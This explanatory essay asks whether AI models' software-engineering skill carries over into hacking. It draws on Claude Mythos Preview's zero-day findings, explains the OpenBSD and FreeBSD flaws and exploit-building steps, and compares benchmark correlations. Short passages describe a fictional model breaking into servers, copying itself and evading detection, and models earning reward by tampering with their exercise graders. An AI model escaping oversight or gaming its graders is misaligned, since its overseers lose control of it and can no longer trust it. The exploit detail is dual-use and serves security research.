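# Does skill at software engineering make an AI skilled at hacking?

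## What skills are being compared, and what does it mean to call them entangled?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from an enormous body of text, including computer code, so it can write programs. Companies sell these models as coding agents, which run in a loop with files, tools and a shell (the window where one types commands to a computer), so that they can change a program, run it, see what broke and try again. Hacking means making a computer system do something its owner did not intend, usually to get at data or machines that belong to someone else. Programmers and hackers read the same code and use many of the same tools, and many researchers suspect that a model that improves at one job also improves at the other. If the two skills are entangled in this way, a company cannot build a better AI programmer without also building a better AI hacker. That matters for crime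 and defence, and for the concern that an AI might one day take computing power or access that nobody gave it.

### Two kinds of work

A programmer at an online shop writes code when, for example, she adds a box for discount codes to the checkout page. She debugs when customers complain that the total is wrong and she looks for the faulty line. She reviews when she reads a colleague's change before it goes live, and she patches when she releases a fix for software that people already use. Apart from the writing, most of this work is comparing what a program does with what somebody meant it to do.

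An attacker makes the same comparison for a different reason. Suppose a customer of the shop notices that the web address of her invoice ends in 1041. She changes it to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice. She has found a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. Finding such flaws, in source code or in compiled programs, is called vulnerability discovery. A flaw that nobody at the company maintaining the software knows about is called a zero-day.

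Next she writes a ten-line script that goes through every invoice number and saves the results. The script is an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is called exploit development, and it is rarely this easy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares it to making a lockpick to suit a weakness in a lock's design. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), warns against treating discovery and exploit development as the same skill. In its example, an attacker finds a place where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Crashing the program with that flaw is a different task from choosing the input so precisely that the program runs the attacker's own instructions, which is known as arbitrary code execution. Modern systems have layers of defence, so a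 single flaw often gives the attacker only one small forbidden power, such as reading a piece of memory. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls these powers primitives, and the attacker still has to combine them into a complete attack.

Network operation is the rest of an intrusion: surveying the target, using credentials, moving between machines and staying unnoticed. The attackers who robbed the credit agency Equifax in 2017 got in through a flaw in a web server, found passwords stored as plain text and used them to reach dozens of databases. The *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security skills, also lists gathering public information about the target's staff, relying on tools already installed on the victim's machines, leaving little evidence for investigators, and tricking employees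 into handing over passwords. Some of these skills have little to do with programming.

The overlap is clearest in how researchers now search for security flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release to selected partners because of its skill at security tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used the model to look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, started Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, which programmers use for everyday work) and in effect told it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and adjusted its guess. The shop's programmer does much the same when the total comes out wrong.

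### How people test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring them. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, gives a model the source code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the model's fix. Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line.

Most security benchmarks have the four parts that *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes: a sealed-off target, the information the tester hands over, the tools the model may use, and a grader. How hard the task is depends on the information. A model that gets only the source code is in the position of someone looking for a zero-day. A model that also gets a description of the flaw, or the patch that fixed it, is in the position of an attacker who has read about a flaw that many machines still have.

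In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which proves that it succeeded. Cybench, a collection of 40 such tasks from human competitions, rates each by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Flags are all or nothing, so a model that found the flaw but could not exploit it scores zero, the same as one that found nothing. ExploitBench gives partial credit. Its 41 tasks concern flaws in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs JavaScript, and a model earns credit for reaching the faulty code, more for causing a crash, and so on up to arbitrary code execution.

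A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model attempts a full multi-step attack. The British government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first survey to complete takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These ranges therefore test whether a model can move through a network, but hardly test whether it can do so unnoticed.

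Researchers can compare a model's software and security skills using time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and measure how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it works for two hours. METR, a research organisation, made the measure well known for software tasks, and others have since applied it to security tasks. Both scales use hours, but an hour of a programmer's work and an hour of a security expert's work may not be equally hard for a model.

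A benchmark is saturated when models score about as high as the test allows. The ceiling is often below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes or have no solution. ExploitGym tests whether a model can achieve arbitrary code execution through each of 898 real flaws. Its makers told Epoch AI that this is possible for perhaps 60–70% of them in the default setting, so Epoch AI counts 65%, or about 584 flaws, as full marks. Epoch AI thinks saturation is one reason why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked level with Mythos Preview before harder exploit tests came out. Tests on simulated networks become saturated too. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, the newer Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently take over the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network. When a coding test is saturated and a security test is not, or the reverse, comparing their scores gives little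 evidence of whether the two skills improve together.

A model may also score well on benchmarks built from published flaws by recalling the answers from its training text. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because a model cannot recall a flaw that nobody has written about.

### How the claim arose

For some years the link looked weak. Models in 2024 could turn a simple request into working code, but they failed at most security tasks. The best of them solved 17.5% of Cybench's tasks without hints, and none solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The AI Security Institute says that the best models of early 2024 "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

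*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, built around a fictional company and its models. The chapter for late 2025 contains a prediction that people now quote, that the training environments that teach the company's model, Agent-1, to write code and browse the web on its own "also make it a good hacker". (A training environment is a practice setting in which a model attempts tasks and gets marked.) This is narrower than the usual paraphrase, because it concerns what a particular kind of training teaches, that training includes web browsing, and the prediction is of a good hacker rather than a superhuman one. The story gives the prediction one sentence before moving on to bioweapons.

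The chapter for January 2027 makes a much stronger prediction. The company's safety team finds that the next model, Agent-2, could plan and carry out a break-in to AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, though the team has not learned whether it would try to. A model that did this would need to be able to operate inside a network undetected, as well as find vulnerabilities and exploit them. Someone can accept the 2025 prediction and still doubt that coding practice would give a model all of these skills.

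### Three senses of "entangled"

Coding and hacking skills are entangled if the same underlying ability serves both. One likely example is the ability to follow a value through a program. A shop's programmer uses it to find out why a total is wrong, and an attacker uses it to find out whether something a stranger types can reach the database. Irregular left coding out of its list of attack skills, and one reason it gives is that nobody can draw a clear line between the two. Its staff add that one could just as well argue for testing a model's English. They think a high correlation between coding and security skill in AI systems is "probably true". But they kept writing malicious software as a separate item because, in their experience, it differs enough from ordinary programming to need its own tests.

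Coding and hacking are entangled in training if teaching a model one also teaches it the other. This is the claim in the Agent-1 sentence. A shared ability makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. A company could teach its model the rules of a new web framework, which would make it a better programmer and leave its hacking about the same. Training can also entangle the two by accident. Suppose a model doing coding exercises finds that it can get full marks by breaking out of the exercise and tampering with the marker. Training then rewards the break-in, and the model learns some hacking because of a flaw in the exercise environment, whether or not coding and hacking draw on one ability. Commenters on the forum post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's...* speculate about whether something like this happened to Mythos. One argues that if cheating earns a model more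 reward than honest work, training must push it towards security skills. Another asks why a model would learn more from that than from ordinary security exercises.

Entanglement of use means that the same request or output can serve a developer or an attacker, and it is much older than AI. Fuzzers are programs that feed random input to other programs and watch for crashes. When they first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. These fuzzers cannot write software and nobody trains them, so only their use is entangled. A patch is also useful to both sides, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Conversely, a request to wipe the traces of a break-in from a server calls for ordinary scripting, but no honest developer has a reason to make it.

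What a company can do about an AI's hacking skill depends on the sense in which that skill is entangled with coding. If the entanglement came only from leaky training environments, the company could repair them. If attackers' requests mostly look different from developers' requests, it could block the attackers' requests. If both skills draw on a shared ability, the problem is harder to deal with, because whatever weakens the hacking may weaken the coding too.

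### Three positions

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill was a "downstream consequence" of improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the capacity to work for long stretches without help). They say the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. On this view, a developer could not prevent the hacking skill by leaving something out of the training without also losing abilities that customers pay for.

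Others suspect that strong hacking ability comes mainly from cyber training, meaning training on security tasks. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) has the fullest version of this argument. It attributes the ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits hacking because checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and the web is full of software to practise on. Coding skill still matters, because a model needs some successful attacks to learn from, and programming competence lets it achieve the first ones. The post describes itself as highly speculative and based on no inside information, and it contradicts Anthropic's own account. It also makes a testable prediction that, with similar training, openly available models could reach similar hacking ability, probably within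 a year of April 2026. If they did so through coding practice alone, that would support Carlini and colleagues' view.

The remaining position is that the question is too coarse, because only some parts of an attack follow from coding skill. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort divides the work into scanning a large body of code, spotting the flaw, weeding out false alarms, writing the patch and building the exploit, and argues that ability is "jagged" across these. Small, cheap models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but none came up with the trick that Mythos Preview had used to deliver its best-known exploit. Fort writes for AISLE, which has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security work built on many different models. His tests also gave the small models the relevant piece of code already cut out, which made discovery much easier. But there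 is other evidence of unevenness. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic described its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI finds clear evidence that Mythos Preview made a leap in exploit development, and much less clear evidence of one in discovery. This position is compatible with either of the others, since the parts that lag behind coding could be the ones that require cyber training.

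## How much of finding and exploiting a flaw is ordinary programming?

Examining one flaw closely can help show which parts of an attack follow from coding skill. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls and routers, contained a mistake that nobody noticed for 27 years, until Claude Mythos Preview found it. The developers have since fixed it, and Anthropic has publicly explained how the original assumption led to the crash.

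### A mistake from 1998

When a computer sends data over the internet, it numbers the bytes so that the receiver can report which ones arrived. Suppose a machine running OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver reports that it has 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD records the gap, 11 to 14, in a list of bytes it may have to send again. For each new report, the code goes through this list and shrinks or deletes the gaps that the report fills. If the report reveals another gap further on, the code adds a new entry to the end of the list.

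That last step works only if the list still has an entry to attach something to. The programmer was sure it would. OpenBSD (2026) published its fix with the surrounding code, which includes the programmer's comment (a note to other programmers, which the computer ignores) that the last gap is there "and it's not NULL". NULL is the value of a reference that points at nothing.

This confidence was reasonable because no report can both fill the only gap in the list and reveal a new one. To fill the gap, a report has to begin at or before the start of the gap, but to reveal a new one, it has to begin after the last byte that the receiver has reported so far.

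A reviewer who reads the comment should ask what guarantees it and look for a way to reach that line with an empty list. An attacker looks for the same thing, hoping to find it. An engineer debugging a crash at that line can already see that the list was empty, and works backwards to find out what emptied it.

The code threw away any report that ended beyond the last byte sent, but it did not check where a report began. Carlini and colleagues point out that this omission is usually harmless, because a report covering bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as one covering 1 to 10. A reviewer may notice the omission and ask for the missing check, or let it go because nothing breaks. The engineer investigating the crash will probably pass over it at first, since nothing failed there. For an attacker the omission is worth remembering, because it lets a stranger put any number into the program.

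Byte numbers go up to about 4.3 billion and then start again at zero, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve, so OpenBSD can't tell which of two bytes comes first by checking which number is bigger. Instead, it subtracts one number from the other, in effect measuring the shorter way round the clock, and checks whether the result is negative. This works as long as the two numbers are less than half the range apart, which they always are in legitimate traffic.

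If the only gap starts at two o'clock, the last reported byte is at five, and a report begins at ten, then the report begins four hours before the gap and five hours after the last reported byte. The code therefore treats it as coming both before the gap and after everything reported so far, which was supposed to be impossible. It deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new one to the end of the now empty list, and writes to a location that does not exist, which crashes the whole machine.

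A good programmer already knows everything needed to understand this flaw. The mistake is hard to see because it is spread out. The comparison is a familiar line that has worked for decades, and the comment is about a hundred lines below the one-sided check. A reviewer has to remember the condition on which the comparison depends and connect it with the missing check. An attacker asks whether any number meets both conditions at once. An engineer does much the same when a bug appears on only one customer's machine and she has to work out which input could have caused it.

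OpenBSD's developers fixed the crash with two changes, either of which would have prevented it. The code now ignores a report that begins before the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement, and it confirms that a last gap exists before attaching anything to it. Making both changes was ordinary engineering judgement, because the first keeps out a bad number and the second prevents a crash at that line of code even if something else goes wrong earlier. A careful engineer would also write a test that recreates the bad report, to check that the crash is gone and doesn't return. An attacker would need only that test to crash a machine without the fix.

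Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, asks whether the flaw was as dramatic as the headlines suggested. The developers released a three-line fix on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and labelled it a "reliability fix". Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD, because an attacker could use it to crash machines remotely and repeatedly. The assessments differ mostly because Plura considers ordinary use, while Carlini and colleagues consider someone trying to cause the crash.

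An attacker who only wants to knock a machine off the network can stop at the crash, but taking control of the machine requires much more work, none of which an engineer has reason to do. The same search method found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and Mythos Preview developed it into an attack that took control. The flaw was a length limit that let in more data than the space for it could hold. An engineer could fix it by correcting the limit. To exploit it, Mythos Preview had to establish that the standard defence against such overflows happened not to cover this piece of code, and learn two facts about the target machine before the faulty code would accept its data. It then assembled the attack from fragments of the system's own code, found that the result was more than five times too long for the available space, and split it across six requests.

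### Programming a machine that nobody designed

Security researchers call the thing that such an attacker programs a "weird machine", a phrase that comes from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?*. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how exploitation "started to look like programming". In the classic attack, the attacker overflowed a space in memory with their own code and made the program jump to it. One defence is to refuse to run anything stored in that part of memory. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed how to get round this defence by using only code the target already contained. By 2000 others were stringing together several pieces of the target's code, and soon they could use almost any scrap of it.

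They describe the work in three steps. The attacker finds the parts of the target that let input change its internal state, reduces the effects to small, reliable operations, and combines these into a program. They regard the last two steps as a well-understood craft, and say that the first still needs explaining. They also write that a successful exploit is always evidence that somebody made an incorrect assumption about the system. The comment in OpenBSD is a very clear example.

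*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) turned this folklore into definitions. A developer intends a machine with a limited set of states, and the program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which has vastly more possible states. Some of the computer's states correspond to a state of the intended machine, and others are intermediate steps that always lead to one. Dullien calls the remaining states weird states. OpenBSD is in a weird state when it is about to extend a list that has no end, because the intended machine has no such state.

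In most weird states, the program does not crash at once. It keeps running on data its author never planned for, and each further input changes memory again. Whoever supplies the input is in effect writing a program, with the target's code acting as the processor. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a normal starting state, pushing the computer into a weird state, and programming it from there until it violates a security property of the intended machine.

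His worked example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, and later gets the secret back by sending the password again. Passwords and secrets are numbers with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so that for an attacker who sends *n* inputs:

P(the attacker obtains a stranger's secret) ≤ *n* / 2³²

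Dullien writes this server twice. One version keeps its records in a plain table and searches the whole table each time. The other is faster because it chains the records together, with each record holding a password, a secret and the location of the next record. Both meet the specification. Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program at any moment and flip a single bit almost anywhere in its memory.

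An attacker can defeat the chained version by flipping one bit. They arrange the records so that one of their own is next to the stranger's, then flip a bit so that a location points one cell too far along. The program then reads the attacker's record starting one cell late, so it treats the attacker's secret as the password and the stranger's password as the record's third cell. When the attacker retrieves this record, the program marks its cells as free and, as routine bookkeeping, writes a location number over the third cell. This replaces the stranger's password with a number the attacker can predict, and the attacker sends that number to receive the stranger's secret.

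Being able to flip bits gives an attacker almost no advantage against the plain table. Dullien proves that an attacker without this ability could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra steps, which barely improve odds of one in billions.

Devising the attack on the chained version takes programming skill, because the attacker has to know what every cell contains after every step, just as a programmer does when tracing a fault through the same records. But nothing in an engineer's normal work would show that only one of the two servers can be exploited. Both would pass any test of whether the server does its job, and an engineer choosing between them would probably pick the vulnerable one because it is faster.

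The attacker also has no documentation to work from. Dullien writes that a vulnerability provides the instructions of "a computer that has never been programmed before". Nobody designed that computer to be convenient, and the attacker has to discover what each instruction does. Even specialists misjudge which flaws can be exploited. Dullien lists cases in which much of the security community was convinced that a flaw was unexploitable until somebody exploited it. Carlini and colleagues say that they too might have dismissed FreeBSD's flaw after reading the code, because they would have expected the standard defence to protect it. They say that only the attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the defence was absent.

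In *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, Bratus and Shubina say the "only technical difference" between exploits and other programs is that an exploit produces computation that the target's engineers did not anticipate and its vendor does not want, and depends on a deeper understanding of how the target really works. Debugging, error recovery and patching a running program, they say, depend on the same techniques. They were arguing against laws to restrict exploits, so they had a reason to make the difference look small. In *Composition Patterns of Hacking*, written with Bangert and others, they argue that exploit developers study properties of software "that are not studied elsewhere" and use engineering techniques of their own. The two claims are compatible if exploit development is a specialism within programming, like writing compilers, which requires programming skill but which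 most programmers could not do well without further preparation.

### The loop of guessing and checking

Fixing a program and finding a flaw in one are also alike in how a language model can check whether it has succeeded. A coding agent that is fixing a program can run the test suite. An agent searching for a flaw in how a program uses memory can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it accesses memory it shouldn't. If the tool reports an error, the flaw is real, even if the agent's explanation is confused.

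Language models make things up, so a model asked to list the security problems in a piece of code may return a long list of plausible but false ones. With a crash detector, Carlini and colleagues could discard the false ones automatically. They reported 112 flaws to the makers of Firefox, all found by Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real.

The researchers' search with Mythos Preview needed very little beyond the coding agent and a one-paragraph instruction. They ran many copies and pointed each at a different file, to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. To decide which files to search first, they had Claude score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins may get a 5. The copies started with the highest-scoring files and worked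 down. At the end, the researchers gave each report to another copy of the model and asked whether it was "real and interesting", to weed out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that nearly every large video service uses, cost about $10,000.

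The set-up is so plain that the skill must be in the model and not in a security tool around it. The set-up is weaker evidence of where the model got the skill, because a model trained for months on security exercises could work the same way inside the same coding agent.

The loop also works for writing exploits, since an attack either gives control of the machine or does not. Carlini and colleagues, who are not specialists in operating-system kernels, spent several days checking two of the model's Linux exploits and still expected to have made mistakes in their explanation. But they were sure the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine.

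Many flaws cause no crash or memory error that would reveal them. When an online shop shows a customer a stranger's invoice, the program runs normally, and only someone who knows that invoices are private can tell that something is wrong. Carlini and colleagues call these logic bugs, and say that they lose their near-perfect way of confirming reports for them. They also say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it does, and that it found ways to log in without a password. None of the logic bugs they had reported in web applications had been fixed when they wrote, so they gave no details and outsiders could not check these findings.

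Ordinary programming has the same weakness. A test suite checks only what somebody thought to write down, so a fix can pass every test and still be wrong. A crash detector is a stronger check because a single crash proves that a flaw exists.

### What an attacker needs besides

The first argument for treating hacking as a separate skill is that engineers mostly think about the inputs users will provide, and hackers have to think of others. The video software FFmpeg, for example, contained a flaw for 16 years because of a marker in one of its tables. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and records in the table which slice owns each part of the picture. It used the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owned a part yet. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever had that number. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice's number matches the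 marker, and the program treats areas that no slice owns as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

The marker dates from 2003 and was harmless until a programmer reorganised the code around it in 2010. Normal use would never have revealed the flaw, and 27 years of it did not reveal the one in OpenBSD. An attacker starts by asking what happens in cases that don't come up in normal use. It is hard to say whether this is a skill or a habit. If it is a habit, a model may adopt it easily, because being told to look for a vulnerability already prompts it to think that way.

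Knowledge of memory and defences is a more solid difference. Most modern programming languages hide where things are in memory, and a web developer can have a long career without needing to know. An exploit developer has to know, and operating systems are designed to make this hard to find out. Linux, for example, places its core code and data at random locations each time it starts. An attacker who can write to any location in memory still doesn't know which one to choose. Before they can use that flaw, they need another that lets them read memory and find out where things are. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux exploits by combining two, three or four flaws in this way.

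Bratus and Shubina consider this fitting-in the part of exploit development that takes the most effort. The attacker has to find all the data that matters, change it so that the unexpected computation can run, and keep the changes from crashing everything else. In attacks on operating-system kernels, they write, the code that does this is larger and more complex than the code that deals with the original flaw.

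Carlini and colleagues agree that the work is laborious but think it takes less invention than people suppose. They call exploit writing "mostly mechanical" because it chains together techniques that the field already understands, and they add that most human attackers do not invent techniques either. They expect defences that work by making an attack tedious to weaken, because a model can keep working through tedious steps. They expect hard barriers, such as Linux's random placement, to keep their value. If they are right, exploit developers differ from other programmers mostly in what they have read and how patient they are.

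Someone looking for vulnerabilities can also fail more often than an engineer can. An engineer's program has to handle every input correctly, and one mistake among thousands of good decisions can be a vulnerability, while the person looking for vulnerabilities needs to find only one. The thousand runs on OpenBSD were a success even though the great majority did not find the flaw that made the news. A programming assistant that was right that rarely would be useless for most work, because somebody would have to sort through its failures, and the tests would not catch all of them. A model could therefore become useful for finding flaws while it is still too unreliable to trust with a codebase. In that respect, hacking may need less skill than software engineering.

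This advantage shrinks once the attacker has found a flaw and needs to exploit it. An exploit that combines four flaws fails if any one of them doesn't work as planned, and a good exploit also has to leave the target running normally. An attacker can also only fail a thousand times safely with a private copy of the software to practise on. Against somebody else's live server, failed attempts can crash the target or alert its owner.

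### Are good programmers good at finding flaws?

Human programmers provide some evidence on whether programming skill turns into hacking skill without special training, and the record of long-lived flaws is discouraging. OpenBSD's developers care about security more than almost any other operating system developers, yet they missed the flaw in their code for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues say that every human reviewer and every fuzzer missed the one in FFmpeg, which is among the most heavily tested software in the world. But this record includes only the flaws that reviewers missed, and nobody keeps a list of the ones they caught before release.

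Researchers have also tested developers by giving them code to review that contained a common type of security flaw. Many who missed the flaw found it once they were warned about it, so they could evidently recognise it but had not been looking for it. Dozens of others still could not find it after the warning, so inattention was not their only problem. How often participants reviewed code in their normal work also made a difference, which suggests that at least some of the skill comes from ordinary practice.

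Developers most often say they find security review difficult because they lack training and security knowledge. Most companies provide no such training but still expect developers to catch security problems. Developers also struggle with code from outside libraries and with parts of a program that are safe separately but dangerous together. The OpenBSD flaw was of that last kind, since the missing check and the comparison were harmless until somebody combined them.

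Professional hackers are scarcer than programmers. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of twelve security professionals, describes a chronic shortage of people whom companies can hire to attack their software and report what they find. The shortage would be easier to end if any good programmer could do the job, though pay and interest must also play a part. The work includes tasks that few programmers ever do, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Votipka interviewed and observed experts in reverse engineering for *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, and describes it as an essential and time-consuming part of finding vulnerabilities.

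So good programmers have not routinely found security flaws, but a fair number can once someone tells them to look. A language model may not have the same gap, because it has probably read thousands of hackers' accounts of how attacks work along with the programming manuals, while a programmer may never have read one. Anthropic's one-paragraph instruction prompts the model to look for flaws, as the warning did for the developers. Mythos Preview could also reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, one of a specialist's most laborious jobs, and then search that code in the usual way. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it overnight to find a way to take over a machine, and had a complete working exploit by morning.

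However, broad training data cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on much the same material, yet it was far worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

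## Do models that are better at coding tests also do better at hacking tests?

A single model such as Claude Opus 4.6 can be uneven for reasons that don't apply to others. Researchers can also rank many models by coding score and by hacking score, then compare the two rankings. The models that are best at coding have generally been among the best at hacking too. But rankings on nearly any two tests of language models agree to a fair degree, even when the tests measure unrelated skills, because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. If coding and hacking are specifically linked, their rankings should agree more closely than those for, say, coding and mathematics.

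### How far any two tests agree

Epoch AI has measured how well common benchmarks agree, taking them two at a time. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order in which two tests place the same models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If *n* models took both tests, and *d* is the difference between a model's place on one and its place on the other, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

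The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, if five models take two tests, and the model that came first on one comes third on the other because the two models behind it each move up a place, the correlation is 0.7.

Across all its pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Two benchmarks from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, and two from different categories had 0.68. (Epoch AI's notes on its method list these two figures in the reverse order. But its main text gives them this way round and calls the agreement across categories "nearly as high" as the agreement within them, which makes sense only if 0.68 is the figure across categories.)

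None of the categories is hacking, so neither number measures the link between coding and hacking, but both are useful as a baseline. A correlation of 0.7 between coding and hacking tests would be about what Epoch AI gets for a typical pair of tests from different categories, such as mathematics and reasoning. It would show only that language models get better at hacking as they improve in general.

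Epoch AI also warns against reading much into the exact values. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and the choice of models greatly affects the result. Scores rise with release date and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, so two benchmarks that both cover many years will almost always rank models similarly. METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would beat the older one on practically any test. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in age that another test might well rank some of them differently.

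### Six invented models

A general rise of this kind can make two skills correlate almost perfectly even if they have no closer connection. Suppose a company releases six models at equal intervals and gives each one a coding test and a hacking test, with the invented scores below. The "trend" columns show the values on the straight line that best fits each test's scores, and the "left over" columns show the difference between each score and that line.

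| Model | Coding score | Coding trend | Left over | Hacking score | Hacking trend | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | +3 | 9.5 | 8 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | −3 | 17.5 | 16 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 29 | 32 | −3 |
| 5 | 47 | 50 | −3 | 41.5 | 40 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 63 | 60 | +3 | 49.5 | 48 | +1.5 |

The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps between scores into account, is about 0.98. Multiplying each model's distance from the coding average (35) by its distance from the hacking average (28) and adding up the six products gives 1,400. This is then divided by the square root of 1,786 × 1,147, which are the sums of the squared distances for each test. The rank correlation is exactly 1, because every model beats the one before it on both tests.

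Doing the same with the leftovers gives products of 4.5, −4.5, 0, 0, −4.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. Among these models, coding better than expected for a model's age does not predict hacking better than expected for its age. The 0.98 comes entirely from both scores' upward trends.

The raw correlation can be high whether the leftovers for coding and hacking match or go in opposite directions. If the hacking scores were 11, 13, 24, 32, 37 and 51, the leftovers would match those for coding exactly, and the raw correlation would be 0.999. If they were 5, 19, 24, 32, 43 and 45, every model that was unexpectedly good at coding would be unexpectedly bad at hacking, and the raw correlation would still be 0.95. The rank correlation would be 1 in both cases.

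Real models may well have leftovers that match. Subtracting the trend can also remove too much. Suppose each new model were better mainly because its makers had given it more coding practice, and that practice also made it a better hacker. The link would then be part of the trend, and subtracting the trend would remove it. Finding no correlation among the leftovers is therefore weak evidence that coding practice does not help hacking. The evidence is even weaker with only six models. Their leftovers would have to correlate at about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so a moderate link would go unnoticed.

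Release date is also only a stand-in for general capability. Models released in the same week can differ greatly in size, so controlling only for date would still not separate the effect of coding skill from that of size.

### One scale for many hacking tests

To find out whether a model hacks better than expected for its age, researchers need a reliable trend in hacking ability. Individual tests rarely provide one, because few models have taken the same tests and the older tests are now too easy. Epoch AI addresses the general version of this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose that several models took both Cybench and ExploitGym and did far better on Cybench. ExploitGym must then be harder, so a model that scored 30% on ExploitGym alone is rated higher than one that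 scored 30% on Cybench alone. With enough overlaps, a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

For its study of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI adapted this method to about fifteen security benchmarks and called the result the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag tasks, simulated networks, and tests that give the model a known flaw to exploit. One benchmark, by Anthropic, consists of 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain (programs that hold and move digital money) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Most of the scores are the average success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each of its simulated networks. Many of the scores come from companies' reports on their own models, and Epoch AI had to read some of them off charts.

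Two tests in the hacking index differ from the rest. Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only one explicitly about defence, and tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks. NL2Bash tests whether they can turn plain English into shell commands, which is ordinary programming, although hackers do it all the time. Including a programming test makes the hacking index agree with a coding index slightly more than it should.

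Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score the difficulty of simulated attacks. It deliberately leaves out software engineering, because coding benchmarks already cover it and including it might make the score a weaker measure of hacking difficulty. It also drops writing malicious software, which was on Irregular's earlier list, because that work breaks down into ordinary engineering, staying hidden, and finding and exploiting flaws. The company still sees value in testing it separately. SOLVE+ rates tasks, not models, so it doesn't yet show whether coding and hacking scores are correlated. If coding scores did predict results on tasks chosen this way, programming questions in the hacking test could not be the explanation.

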